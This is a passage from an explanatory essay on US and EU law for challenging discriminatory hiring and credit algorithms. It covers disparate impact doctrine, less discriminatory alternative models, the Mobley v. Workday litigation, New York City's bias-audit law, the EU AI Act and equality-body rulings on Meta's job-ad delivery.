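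Kim and Eisler also argue that an employer who can't explain a model will struggle to prove that it needs the model. Barocas and Selbst are more convincing on this point, since a correlation can be enough to prove need without an explanation. Kim and Eisler are more convincing on the first step of a claim, if the worker can get the data.

### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

The third step may be easier with models than with people. Emily Black, Barocas and their colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Some of these models will have smaller disparities than others.

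In an invented example, 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job that half of each group would do well. Model X accepts 45 strong and 5 weak applicants from group A, and 30 strong and 5 weak applicants from group B. Model Y accepts 40 strong and 8 weak applicants from group A, and 38 strong and 5 weak applicants from group B.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 165 | 165 |
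| Accepted from group A | 50 | 48 |
| Accepted from group B | 35 | 43 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An employer that chose X would struggle to explain why it needed X rather than Y. Black and colleagues want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for alternatives like Y, because companies have the data and already compare models when they build them.

The argument is strongest when models make many mistakes. If a model predicted perfectly, no other model could be as accurate and accept different people. So a search would not close the gap in the hypothetical bookkeeping exam, which came from unequal schools. A developer who tries hundreds of models may also pick one that looks fair on the test data only by luck.

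Much also depends on what "equally effective" means. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, it selected many more Black patients but was worse at identifying high-cost patients. A hospital trying to find sick people would call that an improvement, while an insurer trying to save money could call the new model less effective.

### Why so few people sue

Successful lawsuits over biased models are uncommon, even though the models seem to be good targets. Kim and Eisler blame missing information. Applicants often don't know that a model assessed them, or which one. Those who suspect it see only their own result, not how each group fared.

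One of the few successes they mention is a 2023 settlement in which iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, paid $365,000. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had accused it of using software that automatically rejected older applicants. According to the complaint, one applicant got an interview after reapplying with a later date of birth, much as Joe Collier had exposed the program at St George's. But the age limits were a written rule in the software, and a bias spread across hundreds of learned weights would be much harder to detect by comparing two applications.

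Kim and Eisler propose three remedies.

- **Testers.** US courts already let people who pose as renters sue over housing discrimination. Researchers and civil rights groups could send fictitious applications to a model in the same way. This needs little cooperation from the employer but a lot of applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one An and colleagues found for Black men, 1.4 points at a pass rate of 35%, testers would need about 18,000 separate applications per group. Matched pairs would take fewer.
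- **Reporting.** Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report outcomes by protected group. Large American employers already report the race and sex of their workforce. The reports would have to cover individual positions, because the pymetrics disparities disappeared when its researchers combined all of them.
- **Audit rights.** Regulators could demand a model's overall results for each group without asking for source code. This would get around most objections about trade secrets, but only a regulator that wants to bring such cases would use it.

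### The retreat of disparate impact

The US federal government no longer wants to challenge biased models. Bains recounts that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to abandon disparate impact as far as possible, and that in December the Justice Department repealed rules that had applied it to recipients of federal money. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional and interpreted all three steps of a Title VII claim in the employer's favor.

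When filing the lawsuit, before gaining access to the employer's records, the worker would have to allege facts showing that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer would need to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and similar screens are related to the job. Any alternative practice the worker proposes would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and the employer would win if that is "reasonably debatable".

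A court that adopted this reading would make the problems Barocas and Selbst described considerably worse. The first step would require workers to know in advance what Kim and Eisler say workers can't find out. Almost any model that predicts better than chance could pass the second step.

The opinion may also discourage employers from fixing their models. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral measure to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that switched from model X to model Y to help group B might worry about a lawsuit from group A. Yet the office also expects workers to propose alternatives with less impact, so adopting one can't always be illegal. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep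 testing for bias.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion against the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines doesn't bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion also leaves Title VII unchanged and doesn't end private or state-law claims. In Illinois, for instance, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI that has a discriminatory effect. In a footnote, the opinion leaves the separate federal law on age discrimination out of its analysis, which matters for the most important pending case.

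### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him, some within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. He sued Workday in February 2023. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes the accusation.

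Workday doesn't hire for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether the company could be liable. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, because it was plausible that they had delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

On May 16, 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Kim and Eisler point to her description of the system as a "unified policy", the kind of common practice the Wal-Mart plaintiffs lacked.

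That was only a preliminary ruling, and Workday is now contesting it. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class claims as well, and on November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

- The case concerns three features built by two companies and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
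- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that any of these features assessed them.
- The data that the plaintiffs obtained from Workday don't include applicants' ages. Their expert did not analyze age and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

The last point is weaker than it sounds, because employers everywhere reject most applications, and a few people's accounts can't show a difference of several percentage points. The other points are central to Kim and Eisler's argument. Workday denies that there is one flat process, and after more than three years of litigation the plaintiffs still lack the figures needed to measure a disparity by age. No court has yet decided whether the software is biased. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

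Disputes over which claims the law allows have also held the case up. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, a view that two federal appeals courts share, HR Dive reports. In June it failed to get the plaintiffs' claims under California law thrown out, because Lin ruled that Workday's headquarters in the state were enough to support them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

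### New York City's audit law

New York City requires some of the disclosure that Mobley's lawyers are still seeking. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has let employers screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. It must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask what kind of data the tool collects and from where, but the law doesn't entitle them to their score or the reasons for it.

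The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use that ratio as evidence. Audits don't have to cover age or disability. They can also pool data from several employers, which could hide disparities at any one of them.

The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

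New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a bias audit and notify candidates, but few employers seem to think it applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or didn't use a tool the law covers.

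Enforcement has also been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) notes that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce the rules because victims can't see the harm. The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

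### What Europeans can ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and much of policing as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must document what they assume the data measure, which could reveal label bias of the kind Obermeyer's team found. They must also watch for feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict safeguards.

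| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| A person whom a high-risk system's output seriously affects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Workers and their representatives | Notice before their employer uses a high-risk system at work |
| An organization that buys a system | Instructions covering its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups |
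| Equality bodies and similar authorities | Documents that the act requires companies to keep, and a test of the system if these aren't enough |
| Market regulators | Documents and training data, and source code in limited circumstances |

Nobody listed in the first two rows of the table gets results broken down by group. Kim and Eisler point out that the act requires some organizations to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it, but doesn't require them to report outcomes regularly.

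Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until these duties start.

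Older laws already give people limited help in challenging a model. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can count as such a decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

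EU discrimination law also shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. An opaque model is therefore riskier to defend in Europe than under the American opinion of June 2026.

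Two decisions about Facebook job advertisements show how people can challenge a biased model without access to it. When an employer buys an advertisement, Facebook's software chooses which users see it, partly by predicting who will click. The campaign group Global Witness bought advertisements for real jobs without asking Facebook to target either sex, then checked the audience figures that Facebook gives advertisers. In its first British test, published in 2021, men made up 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

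Global Witness and women's rights groups took similar results to the equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. Both bodies ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, without having to prove that it intended to discriminate or find a discriminatory rule in its code. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had made an unlawful distinction by sex and had failed to show otherwise. That October, France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do in response.

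The gap may partly reflect who clicks on such advertisements, in which case the software had learned a real pattern and acted on it. EU law would still require the company to justify the disparity. The case was unusually easy to investigate because Facebook gave anyone who bought an advertisement a breakdown of its audience by sex, whereas a rejected job applicant has no such report. Neither equality body's decision is legally binding, so forcing Meta to change the system would take a court case.
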